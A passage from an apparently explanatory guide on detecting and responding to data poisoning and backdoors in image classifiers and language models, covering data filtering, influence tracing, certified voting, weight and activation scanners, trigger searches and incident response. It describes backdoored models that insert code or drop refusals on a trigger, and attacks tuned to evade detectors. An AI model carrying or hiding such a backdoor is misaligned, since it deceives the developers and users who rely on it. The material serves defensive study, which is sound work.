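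The table shows the percentage of mislabelled poisoned images that each method removed from CIFAR-10. For the clean-label attack, it shows the percentage of all poisoned images removed. Each attack used 150 of these images, and the adaptive attacks also used 150 or 300 correctly labelled images with the trigger. SPECTRE is a later method that builds on spectral signatures.

| Attack | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
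|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch, false labels | 98.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Blended pattern, false labels | 53.8% | 0.0% | 96.4% |
| Clean-label with a trigger | 94.4% | 33.3% | 100.0% |
| Adaptive blended pattern | 13.3% | 0.0% | 6.9% |
| Adaptive patches | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

After SPECTRE and retraining, the adaptive attacks still worked 69.0% and 94.8% of the time. With no defence in place, making the blended attack harder to detect lowered its success rate from 89.0% to 76.5%. The attacks also became easier to detect when Qi and colleagues used 1,000 mislabelled images, which limits how much poison an attacker can add.

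The clean-label results show that these methods can detect a backdoor even when the poisoned images are correctly labeled, because the model still learns the trigger. But removing most of the poisoned images may not stop the attack. Filtering with spectral signatures left only about eight of the 150 clean-label poisoned images, and the attack still worked 40.8% of the time.

Feature collision may need only one poisoned image, which can't form a cluster. However, when the developer compares features, the nearest neighbours of the poisoned "dog" from the earlier example are mostly labelled "fish". *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes a defence that looks for images whose labels differ from those of most of their nearest neighbours.

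Language-model training data is harder to check because most of it has no labels to group by. *GradSentry* (2026) avoids clustering by examining the gradient of each fine-tuning example separately and measuring how evenly it is spread over different directions. The reasoning is that a poisoned example has to teach both the ordinary task and the link between trigger and payload, so its gradient should be more spread out. An attack without that link might not produce this spread.

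### Tracing a behaviour to its source

If a trial model already misbehaves, the developer can work backwards to the examples responsible. Influence functions estimate how much a model's output would change if one training example had more or less weight, which *IF-GUIDE* (2025) uses to weaken the effect of toxic examples during training. For an example x and an output f, such as the probability of the payload, the estimate is

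influence of x on f ≈ −∇fᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(x).

∇f measures how the output changes with the weights, and the other terms are those of the weight-shift formula given earlier. In the threshold example, the poison raised the average of the 110 A-examples to 4. If f is that average, a poisoned point at 24 has an influence of 20, and an ordinary point at 2 has an influence of −2. Dividing by 110 gives the approximate effect of removing each point, which is to lower the average by about 0.18 for the poisoned point and raise it by about 0.02 for the ordinary one. The poisoned points would be at the top of the list.

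Having to choose f first is the main obstacle to finding backdoors with influence functions. Tran and colleagues note that these functions don't apply directly to backdoors, because a backdoored model gives the right answers on ordinary test inputs. The developer therefore needs at least one triggered example to trace back to the training data.

The list is also hard to verify. H is far too big to calculate for large models, so researchers use various approximations. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one type of method may give an incomplete view, and that someone could pick the method that supports the claim they want to make. Removing the suspected examples and retraining is a more direct test, but it can take a lot of computing time. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn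 grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor) on such checks.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) evaluates tracing methods by planting known poison and counting how much of it appears near the top of each method's list. The coding-agent company could do the same with the registered examples from its own poisoning test. If a method can't find those examples, the company shouldn't trust it to clear a dataset.

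### Screening by language models

Developers can ask a language model to read each example and flag anything suspicious. This works well when the poisoned examples are visibly odd. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that a judge based on GPT-5.1-mini caught every poisoned example in a dataset with a conspicuous trigger word, though it also flagged 6.0% of the clean examples.

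Poisoned training data can look ordinary. In one experiment, researchers told a language model, Gemma 3, to love a subject, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and to give short answers to general requests. They removed every answer that seemed to favour the subject, using about 100 search patterns and three checks by a language model. The remaining examples included a temperature conversion and a one-line definition of an API. Models trained on these answers still began to name the subject as their favourite, while models trained on clean answers almost never did.

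The screening methods caught at most 6% of the poison in every case where the paper reports a detection rate, even when the judge knew the subject and exactly how the attack worked. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after training on the filtered data. The baseline is the result after removing 10% of the examples at random.

| Target | Baseline | Fully informed judge | Every answer paraphrased |
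|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| Ronald Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

Paraphrasing cut three of the four rates by at least half, though Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal. It was less effective on the larger GPT-4.1, which still named Reagan 60% of the time.

In their main experiments, Draganov and colleagues poisoned every example. This is realistic if a company buys a whole dataset from one supplier, but not if only one of its 20 contractors is malicious. It also made the test unusually hard for methods that look for outliers, since there was no clean majority to compare with. Neither spectral signatures nor activation clustering stopped the attack, but they ran both on features from a general-purpose text model instead of a model trained on the poisoned data. The results are therefore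 weak evidence of how the original methods would perform on a partly poisoned dataset.

The share of poisoned examples mattered more than their number, unlike in the backdoor experiments by Souly and colleagues. For instance, 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. Combining data from several independent suppliers should therefore weaken this attack.

Screening can fail when only a small share of the data is poisoned. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on a dataset that was about 2% poison, which was designed to make a model leak private data. Most set-ups found none of it. The best had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 would mean it found all the poison and flagged nothing else.

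### False alarms when poison is rare

Even a very accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when almost all the data is clean. If 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, a filter that catches 99% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean ones will flag about 248 poisoned documents and 100,000 clean ones.

- **Poisoned documents caught:** 250 × 0.99 = 247.5
- **Poisoned documents missed:** 250 × 0.01 = 2.5, so two or three
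- **Clean documents flagged:** 99,999,750 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000

Only about one flagged document in 400 is poisoned, so a flag from this filter is very weak evidence that a document is poisoned. If a person took a minute to check each flagged document, the work would take nearly 1,700 hours.

The filter could still be a good defence if the developer discards everything it flags. That would remove 0.1% of the data and leave far fewer poisoned documents than the 250 that planted a gibberish backdoor. An attacker would have to supply 25,000 poisoned documents to get 250 past the filter.

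This assumes that the filter catches 99% of whatever the attacker writes. But the documents in one attack tend to resemble each other, so a filter may catch nearly all of them or nearly none. A filter that catches 99% on average over many attacks could still miss every document in one of them.

Real filters also tend to raise more false alarms. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for image-and-text data, caught at least 90% of the poison in each of 19 test datasets but wrongly flagged up to 16.2% of the clean examples. At the worst of those rates, a filter run on 100 million documents would miss 25 of the 250 poisoned ones and discard about 16 million clean ones. A competing filter caught an average of 46.9% of the poison and wrongly flagged 23.0% of the clean data.

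Filtering is much more practical for a small dataset with a higher proportion of poison. If 1,000 of the coding-agent company's 40,000 examples are poisoned, the filter that catches 99% of poisoned examples and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones would flag 990 poisoned examples and only 39 clean ones. People could easily review all 1,029. If the filter wrongly flagged 7.8% of clean examples, as one of the judges in *Phantom Transfer* did, reviewers would have about 3,000 false alarms to check.

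### Splitting the data and taking a vote

The detection methods above can all fail against an attacker who studies them. A certified defence instead guarantees that a limited amount of poisoned data, whatever it looks like, can't change a particular answer. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) does this by dividing the training data into separate parts, training a classifier on each and taking a vote.

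A fixed formula assigns each example to a part of the training set using only the example's own content. Adding one poisoned example therefore changes only one part and the classifier trained on it, so it can change at most one vote, whatever answer that classifier gives.

Suppose 150 classifiers label an email "legitimate" and 90 label it "spam". Each poisoned example can move at most one vote from the first group to the second, which reduces the lead by two. The number of poisoned examples that the result is sure to withstand is

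(150 − 90) / 2 = 30.

Thirty changed votes would produce a 120–120 tie. If ties go to "spam", the guarantee covers only 29. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes one example and adds another, possibly in a different part.

The guarantee also covers backdoors if it is calculated for the email with the trigger in it. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this assumes the trigger wouldn't fool classifiers trained on clean data.

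The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each classifier learns from very little data. If 250 classifiers share the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10, each gets only 200. Adding classifiers allows a bigger lead in the vote but makes each one less reliable. On handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of the test answers against more than 500 added or removed images. On CIFAR-10, they could do so against only nine, far fewer than the 150 or 250 poisoned images in the backdoor experiments above.

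*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets stronger guarantees by using each example in several classifiers, according to a fixed plan. But there may be little room for further improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, voting methods that use the most data-efficient way of learning are already within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

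The method doesn't carry over to pretraining. Withstanding 250 poisoned documents requires a lead of 500 votes, which takes at least 500 language models even if they all agree. Each would be trained on a five-hundredth of the text, and the developer would have to run all of them for every answer. Chatbots also answer in free text, so two models can give the same answer in different words, and there is no simple way to count votes. Training must also be exactly repeatable, which is hard to achieve on thousands of processors.

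A spam filter is a much better fit, because it has only two labels and takes little compute to train. The email provider could also divide the data by account instead of by message, so that all the reports from one account go to the same classifier. If 80 of 101 classifiers labeled an email legitimate and the other 21 labeled it spam, an attacker would need at least 30 accounts to change the result, however many reports each account sent.

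## Checking a trained model for backdoors

The checks in the previous section need the training data. The coding-agent company has the 40,000 examples its contractors wrote, but it has only the weights of the open-weight model it downloaded. If someone planted a backdoor in that model, the company has to find it in the weights or in the model's behaviour.

The company should first scan the model file for ordinary malware, because an attacker can hide code in it that runs as soon as someone loads the model. Existing security software can look for this code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a learned backdoor as a separate and subtler problem. The model has learned to respond to a trigger, and the file may contain no malicious code.

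The methods an inspector can use depend on what they have access to. With only the model's weights, they can look for unusual statistics, search for a trigger, or try to get the model to reproduce the poisoned training data. The search is easier if they know which behaviour to look for or have an earlier version of the model. An inspector who can only query the model has the fewest options.

### Statistics on the weights

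Much of the evidence comes from TrojAI, a research programme that began in 2020 under IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes a series of test rounds. For each round, the organisers trained some clean models and some with backdoors, which they called trojans. They gave research teams some of these models as labelled examples and kept the others secret. Many rounds provided 120 to 288 examples, but some later ones provided only one clean model and one poisoned model. The teams submitted detection programs, which the organisers ran on the secret models. The rounds covered image classifiers, object detectors, language models, game-playing agents and malware detectors.

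The main measure was the AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The quickest detectors never ran the suspect model on any input. They worked in four steps:

1. Calculate summary figures for each layer's weights, such as the average, the extremes and the spread.
2. Combine these figures into one list for each model.
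3. Train an ordinary classifier on the lists from models already known to be clean or poisoned.
4. Use that classifier on the suspect model's list.

In many image classifiers, each class has its own row of weights in the last layer. A backdoor can make the sum of the weights unusually large for the attacker's target class, because the model has to assign many more kinds of input to that class than to the others. If nine rows add up to between 3 and 5 and the tenth adds up to 12, the tenth may belong to the attacker's class.

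The table gives the AUC in four rounds for summary figures, for a simple classifier that used the individual weights, and for the best of the other detectors.

| Models tested | Summary figures | Individual weights | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detectors | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents, first round | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question-answering models | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
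| Game-playing agents, second round | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Reese and colleagues found that weight statistics became less reliable as models grew. A large network can spread a backdoor over many small changes. Suppose the backdoor needs a total change of 10 and individual weights normally vary by about 0.05. Spread over 100 weights, the change is 0.1 each, twice the normal variation, but over 10,000 weights it is only 0.001 each, too small to stand out. Larger models also give the detector more figures to learn from, so it needs more example models to avoid learning accidental patterns. The researchers caution that the models they compared also differed in design, which may account for part of the decline.

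The order of the neurons can also mislead a detector that compares weights by position, because swapping two neurons along with their connections moves the weights without changing the network's behaviour. Sorting each layer's weights by value fixes this. It raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for one set of digit classifiers trained from random weights. For models fine-tuned from a shared starting point, however, the positions carry useful information, and sorting lowered the AUC from 0.98 to 0.81 in one case.

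### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion means searching for an input that activates a suspected backdoor, working backwards from the model. For an image classifier, a typical search looks for the pattern t that minimises

average loss(model(x + t), target class) + λ · size(t),

where x stands for each of a set of clean images and λ sets the penalty for a large pattern. The inspector starts with a random pattern and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that makes the model choose the target class more often. They repeat this for every possible target class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others, the model may have a backdoor.

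For example, a pattern might have to cover most of a stop sign before a clean road-sign classifier classifies it as a speed-limit sign, while a pattern the size of a sticky note would be enough for the BadNets model.

Reese and colleagues call inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew larger. In the table, the best method for detecting poisoned object-detection models used inversion and had an AUC of 0.93. Inversion probably works better on large models because it measures behaviour, and a trigger changes the model's answer no matter how many weights the backdoor is spread over.

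Inversion takes far more computing than weight statistics because it requires a separate search for each class. Object detectors are even slower to check, since they classify many regions of each image. Existing tools took about 50 hours per model in a round with a limit of 10 minutes. ODSCAN, a tool built for object detectors, cut this to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising regions early. Attackers can also make the search harder. One research team trained backdoors whose effect changed more sharply around the trigger, which left the search with no gradual slope to follow.

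Trigger words are harder to search for than trigger patterns in images because a word can't be changed in small steps. The tool PICCOLO therefore replaces each unknown word with a list of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which the search can adjust gradually. It reached an AUC of around 0.9 on 3,839 language classifiers.

A chatbot is much harder to check than a classifier, because it has no short list of possible answers to use as targets. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens also allows 32,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²², possible five-token triggers.

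### Natural trojans and detectors that don't transfer

A working trigger doesn't prove that anyone planted it. A model trained on clean data can learn to recognise cows partly by the grass behind them, and adding grass to another picture might then make the model label it a cow. Reese and colleagues call such accidental weaknesses natural trojans. An attacker can exploit them in the same way as planted ones.

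Natural trojans caused many of TrojAI's false alarms. One image classifier performed significantly differently on military facilities when the picture was taken between 8 and 9 in the morning. The Ex-Ray tool tries to separate natural triggers from planted ones by checking which internal features they change. A pattern that makes a model classify stop signs as speed-limit signs is probably natural if it alters the features that normally distinguish the two, but more suspicious if it works through unrelated features, as a yellow square would. Adding Ex-Ray raised the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17–41%.

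Backdoor detectors also transferred poorly between kinds of model. One team's method scored 0.90 on image classifiers and 0.91 on malware detectors but 0.51, about the same as guessing, on object detectors. Many backdoor detectors were sensitive to details such as the learning rate, and teams spent much of their effort tuning them for each round. Some did transfer within a single domain. For example, one built for agents in a maze game scored 0.99 on that game and 0.98 on a modified version without further tuning.

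Most rounds included only backdoors that worked reliably. The organisers later tested the detectors on weaker ones, which an attacker might accept if they could try the trigger many times. For question-answering models, the median fall in AUC was less than 0.05. In a round on larger language models, four teams had scored a perfect 1.0, but one of their detectors did roughly as well as random guessing on a set of 12 models with weaker backdoors. A perfect score in one round does not reliably predict how well a detector will work on a different attack.

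### Getting a model to repeat its poison

A scanner from Microsoft avoids most of the enormous search for text triggers by getting the model to supply the candidates. It relies on memorisation, the tendency of language models to learn parts of their training text word for word. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models often memorised the poisoned examples better than the clean ones. Their scanner works as follows:

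1. The program gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message. The model then writes a message of its own, often one it memorised in fine-tuning. The program does this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words.
2. It groups similar outputs and looks for fragments that appear in at least a third of a group. The fragments from the largest group become the candidates.
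3. It places each candidate in front of a few ordinary questions and gives it a suspicion score.
4. It tests the ten most suspicious candidates on more questions and reports a backdoor if one of them changes the model's answers enough.

The suspicion score combines three signs of a trigger. The first involves attention, the mechanism by which a language model uses earlier tokens to interpret later ones. In poisoned models, the trigger's tokens interacted mainly with each other, and the other tokens in the prompt attended to them only weakly. The trigger also made the model more certain of its next words and made its usual answer much less likely.

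A candidate trigger can activate the backdoor without matching the real trigger exactly. In one small model with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger activated it about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that gave a fixed hostile reply when the input contained a trigger. The scanner detected 36 of them and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found backdoors in five of six models that wrote insecure code after a trigger. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

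These results cover a narrow range of attacks. The 41 models all had the same trigger and payload, and many differed only in their random seed or fine-tuning method. The scanner can search for triggers without information about the payload, but its final test used one measure for fixed replies and another for insecure code, so a different payload might require a new measure. Bullwinkel and colleagues also note that the scanner focuses on fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger.

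The method fails if the model hasn't memorised its poisoned training data. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) planted a backdoor in a model and sampled 512 texts from it, only one of which touched on the backdoor. This tested only the scanner's premise, since the full scanner uses a different prompt and many sampling settings. But step 2 needs fragments that recur, and one output in 512 would not provide them. The planted backdoors responded to the meaning of a prompt, so there may also have been no fixed phrase to find.

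### What a positive result means

No false alarms on 13 clean models is encouraging, but 13 is a small number. The formula used earlier for attacks that never succeed gives a 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate of

1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 21%.

The result is therefore consistent with a false-alarm rate of about one in five. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a red team would have to test about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm.

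As with filters for training data, most alarms can be false when poison is rare. Suppose a company scans 10,000 downloaded models and one in 1,000 has a backdoor. Ten are then poisoned, and a scanner that finds 36 of every 41 would flag about nine of them. The number of clean models it flags could be anything from a handful to thousands:

| False-alarm rate | Poisoned models flagged | Clean models flagged | Chance that a flagged model is poisoned |
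|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 9 | 2,098 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |

Detection methods that produce a candidate trigger have an advantage over weight statistics, which give only a score. The company can test the candidate on new prompts and on similar clean models. If the phrase makes the suspect model write insecure code 80% of the time and has no effect on the clean models, that is much stronger evidence of a backdoor than the original flag.

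### Searching for a known bad behaviour

Sometimes an inspector knows which harmful behavior to look for but not what would trigger it. The coding-agent company, for example, is worried about extra commands. ToxScreen, the benchmark of about 800 backdoored language models described earlier, provides the weights and the behavior to look for, but not the trigger, any training data or a clean model for comparison. Its models have between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters.

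Hughes and colleagues first tried to find planted triggers with three gradient search methods. The simplest starts with five tokens at the end of a harmful request and looks for replacements that make the model begin its answer by agreeing. It uses gradients to find promising replacements, tries them in batches and keeps the best, for up to 300 rounds. None of the three methods found a planted trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, strings that got the model to comply without using the backdoor. This may be because a model has many possible jailbreaks and only one planted trigger, so the search is likely to reach a jailbreak first.

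A simpler method did better. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens, added the real trigger to the list, and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts. They then ranked the candidates by how often the model misbehaved.

This ranking put the true trigger first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. In one 4-billion-parameter model trained to stop refusing harmful requests, the trigger came 345th. These results are more mixed than the summary by Hughes and colleagues, who say that the ranking recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective. Some models were so easy to jailbreak that many random tokens worked as well as the trigger. Even when the trigger ranked first, the result meant little in the model mentioned earlier whose answer changed with almost any random string.

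The test was also much easier than a real search, because the true trigger was always among the candidates and the researchers knew where in the prompt to put it. If an inspector picked 24,000 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 128,000, the chance of including a particular one-token trigger would be 19%. The inspector could test all 128,000 tokens, but there are more than 16 billion possible two-token triggers.

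To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured, for each input, how strongly the model's refusal mechanism depended on its weights. Real triggers reduced this dependence more than most jailbreaks did, so a cutoff on this measure removed most false candidates and kept nearly all the real triggers. They also found that backdoors could shift a model's TruthfulQA score by up to 10 percentage points compared with a clean model fine-tuned in the same way. Scores on three other general tests hardly changed.

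Triggers based on meaning, such as a prompt implying that the year is 2028, need a different kind of search. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for changes to a model's internal activations that would produce the bad behaviour, then tried to interpret those changes to identify the trigger. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing a prompt. To build one, the inspector needs examples that contrast the feared state with normal operation. These can be very general, such as a question about whether the model is doing something dangerous, answered once with "yes" and once with "no". The inspector averages the activations for each answer and subtracts one average from the other:

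d = average(h | yes) − average(h | no)

Here h is the list of activations at a chosen layer. The probe scores a new prompt as h · d, which is high when the activations point in the same direction as the difference d. According to Matsuoka, probes of this kind achieved an AUC above 0.99 on Anthropic's sleeper-agent models.

Such a probe is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to inspecting it beforehand, because it detects the backdoor only when a trigger activates it. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect an inspector to have prompts that activate an unknown backdoor. TrojAI's researchers found that the way the attacker trained the backdoor also significantly affected how well probes worked on language models.

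A signal that reveals a trigger may not control the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied models with harmless backdoors that make them switch from English to French or German after a three-word Latin phrase. It used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly.

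The researchers then switched features off to see whether the backdoor stopped working. In the best case for French, this reduced the rate of language switching by 79 percentage points. In one set of German tests, some features had an F1 score of 0.946 for detecting the trigger, but switching off the selected features reduced the rate by only 2 points. Deleting a feature that responds to a trigger may therefore not repair the model.

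### Comparing a model with an earlier version

If the inspector has the model from before fine-tuning, they can ask what the fine-tuning changed. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared three ways of doing this on backdoored versions of a 4-billion-parameter model:

- Subtract the old weights from the new ones, find the main directions of change in each layer, and translate each direction into the words it makes more likely.
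- Run both models on ordinary text, average the difference in their activations, and translate that into words in the same way.
- Run both models on ordinary text and list the words whose probability most often rises.

If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should appear near the top of these lists. In 11 of 12 tests, the best version of the weight method ranked a word that revealed the backdoor in its top ten. But a real inspector wouldn't know which word to look for and would have to recognise it as suspicious.

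Each approach can be defeated. Activations and outputs on ordinary text reveal a backdoor only if it leaves some trace there, and an attacker can remove most of that trace by penalising the model in training whenever it differs from the original on clean prompts. This hardly affected the weight method, but shuffling the order of the neurons or training only certain layers hid the backdoor from that method and not from the other two. None of the methods Petrowitsch and colleagues tested resisted both kinds of attack, so an inspector should use at least two of them.

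Clean controls are as important here as in a poisoning test. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods, which looks for the trigger in the weights, ranked it as highly in these harmless models as in the backdoored ones. The method had found text that the models had learned to recognise, so the researchers still had to check whether that text changed the models' behaviour.

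Comparing two versions of a model also can't reveal a backdoor that both share. If the coding-agent company compares its finished agent with the model it downloaded, it might find a backdoor introduced by a contractor's poisoned data, but it would miss any backdoor already in the downloaded model.

The method of Haselhorst and colleagues doesn't need the exact earlier version. Their inspector starts with any public model that is believed to be clean and trains it to imitate the suspect:

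1. Run the suspect on around 10,000 ordinary prompts and record its activations.
2. Fine-tune the clean model until its activations on those prompts are as close as possible to the suspect's.
3. Give both models a wide range of new prompts and measure the remaining gap for each one.
4. Read the prompts with the largest gaps and look for a common theme.

The gap for a prompt x is the sum over layers l of the distance between the two models' activations:

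gap(x) = Σ ‖h_l(clean model, x) − h_l(suspect, x)‖

The clean model is trained to imitate the suspect model's ordinary behaviour, without any examples of the trigger, so the backdoor should produce a large gap between the two models' outputs. Prompts similar in meaning to the trigger may produce a smaller gap, and an inspector is likely to have such prompts.

One test model had a backdoor that made it insert a quotation from Voldemort when the user was obsessive about Harry Potter. On one measure, the real triggers scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, but prompts that only came close to the trigger scored 3.7 above. For two other backdoors, these near misses scored less than one standard deviation above ordinary prompts, a difference that would be easy to overlook.

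Haselhorst and colleagues also ranked 518 groups of prompts by their gaps. On a scale where 1 means all the relevant groups are at the top, the ranking for the Harry Potter backdoor scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. The ranking for a sleeper agent triggered by a fixed marker scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order, perhaps because few phrases are close in meaning to an arbitrary marker. The researchers had also specified a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would include them. An inspector with a less suitable collection might do worse.

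They also tested an attacker who knows about the method and trains the suspect model to resemble a clean model on ordinary prompts and on prompts close to the trigger. This training could not hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. The same kind of training did defeat two of the methods that Petrowitsch and colleagues tested, probably because those methods use only ordinary text, not prompts close to the trigger.

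### When only queries are possible

A customer of a closed model can only send prompts and read the answers, and random testing is unlikely to find a rare trigger. If one ordinary request in a million contains the trigger, 10,000 test prompts have a 1% chance of including it.

A backdoor's trigger may be outside the prompt. Matsuoka lists triggers that depend on which tools an agent has, the text of a web page, or what happened over several turns of a conversation. Testing a model in a chat window therefore can't show that it is safe inside an agent.

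Poisoning is easier to find when it affects a whole type of task, because the inspector doesn't have to guess a secret phrase. For example, a poisoned model might mention a certain brand whenever someone asks for a short poem. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) presents an audit for such cases. It needs the outputs of both the fine-tuned model and its base model, and the probabilities each assigns to the most likely next tokens. Many vendors don't provide all of this.

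The audit covers 141 types of task. For each one, the base model writes answers to a set of prompts. The program then gives these texts to both models and compares their predictions for each next token. It selects the three tasks where the predictions differ most.

A large difference may only mean that the model learned the task well, so the program collects new answers from both models. It looks for phrases of up to six words that keep appearing in the fine-tuned model's answers but are absent from the base model's answers and not copied from the prompt. If one of these phrases appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers, the program reports poisoning. For example, a brand name would raise an alarm if it appeared in 68 of 100 poems, but not if it appeared in 45. An attacker who used several brands in turn might stay below the threshold.

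Sun and colleagues tested 216 poisoned models from two families, each fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. They found that the audit worked across a range of settings, with few false alarms, and that stronger attacks were easier to detect. Looking inside the models didn't help the audit find the affected task more reliably. The audit assumes that the affected task is on the inspector's list, which could omit a task as narrow as answering questions about one company's tax returns.

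### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that no detector can catch every backdoor, because some are undetectable in principle. The cryptographers Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved this in 2022 for certain classifiers, using standard assumptions about which mathematical problems are too hard to solve.

The first construction uses digital signatures, like those suppliers can put on training data. The attacker adds a signature checker to a normal classifier. If an input contains a valid signature, the classifier gives the answer the attacker chose. Otherwise it gives its usual answer. To use the backdoor, the attacker slightly changes an input so that it contains a valid signature of its own content.

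An inspector who can only send queries would have to find an input on which this classifier and the clean one disagree. Every such input contains a valid signature, and cryptographers believe forging one without the key is infeasible. Seeing one triggered input doesn't help much, because a different input needs a different signature.

Someone who reads the weights might notice the signature checker, so the second construction hides the backdoor even from an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simpler kind of model, which converts its inputs into randomly chosen features and learns only how to combine them. The attacker chooses features that look random but contain a hidden pattern, then trains the rest of the model honestly. Without the secret key, an inspector can't tell these features from truly random ones in any practical amount of time.

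Both constructions require control of the training process. In the first, the attacker alters the network itself, and in the second they choose the random numbers it is built from. Someone who can only add examples to a dataset can do neither, because the developer's program sets up the network and draws the random numbers. The proof doesn't show that poisoned web pages or contractors' examples can create an undetectable backdoor. It applies when a company pays an untrusted supplier to train a model or downloads one from a stranger, and in those cases passing every test would not prove that the model is clean.

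### Checks for the coding-agent company

The coding-agent company needs different checks for its two main risks. To look for poison introduced by a contractor, it can compare the weights and outputs of the finished agent with those of the model it downloaded. It should make the same comparison for a control model fine-tuned on clean data, because ordinary fine-tuning also changes a model.

The company can start by checking the downloaded model with the memorisation scanner, which doesn't need an earlier version of the model. It should then give the agent each candidate trigger the scanner finds and count how often the agent runs an extra command. It could also add its own candidates, such as its name, its file paths and the names of its main software packages. Hu and colleagues' most effective triggers were ordinary text like this, which a list of random tokens would probably not include.

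The company's poisoning test would leave it with 20 models trained on poisoned data and five trained on clean data. Before deleting these models, the company can use them to check each detection method. It should calculate the detection rate using only the poisoned models in which the backdoor works, since the others have no working backdoor to detect. If a method raises no false alarms on the five clean models, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 5%, the company would need 59 clean models with no false alarms.

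## Responding to suspected poisoning

Suppose that a month after the coding-agent company releases its agent, a developer reports that the agent downloaded and ran a file nobody asked for. The cause could be a backdoor, a prompt injection in something the agent read, or an ordinary mistake. The company needs to find out which, because each requires a different fix.

### Stopping the harm without losing the evidence

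The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises responders to stop any ongoing harm first, using reversible measures. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends making forensic copies before containment. The two conflict only if containment destroys evidence, as clearing an assistant's memory would. The company can withdraw the agent's permissions on the server that runs its tools, which stops the commands and leaves the weights, memory and documents unchanged. It can then copy everything before deleting anything.

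The copies saved for investigators should include the weights and training checkpoints, the training data with its change log, the system prompt and settings, and a full record of the task, including retrieved documents, saved memories, tool calls and the exact output. This record is needed because a language model may answer the same input differently the next time. Microsoft warns that AI systems often keep few logs to protect privacy, which leaves investigators with less evidence. A company therefore has to decide what to log before anything goes wrong.

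The company should also pause any scheduled retraining. Otherwise the suspect data, or the agent's own bad outputs, could end up in the next model too.

### Telling poisoning from a run-time attack

The investigators replay the recorded task on an isolated copy, with fake tools that log commands without running them. One replay is not enough, because an agent that misbehaves in 20% of runs would still produce ten clean runs in a row about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). With 14 runs, the chance that all are clean falls below 5%.

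Once investigators can reproduce the behaviour, they remove the saved memories, the retrieved documents and the rest of the context, one at a time. They then give the full original context to an earlier version of the model.

| What the replays show | Likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| It stops without one document, and the earlier model also misbehaves with it | Prompt injection | Look for instructions in the document |
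| It stops without one document, and the earlier model behaves normally with it | A trigger in the document, or a new model that is easier to hijack | Find the shortest text that causes it |
| It stops without a saved memory | Poisoned memory | Find what the assistant was reading when it saved the memory |
| It continues without any of these, and only in the new model | Poisoning or a flaw from ordinary training | Search the new training data |
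| It continues without any of these, in both models | An older flaw, or a backdoor in the starting weights | Try an unrelated model |

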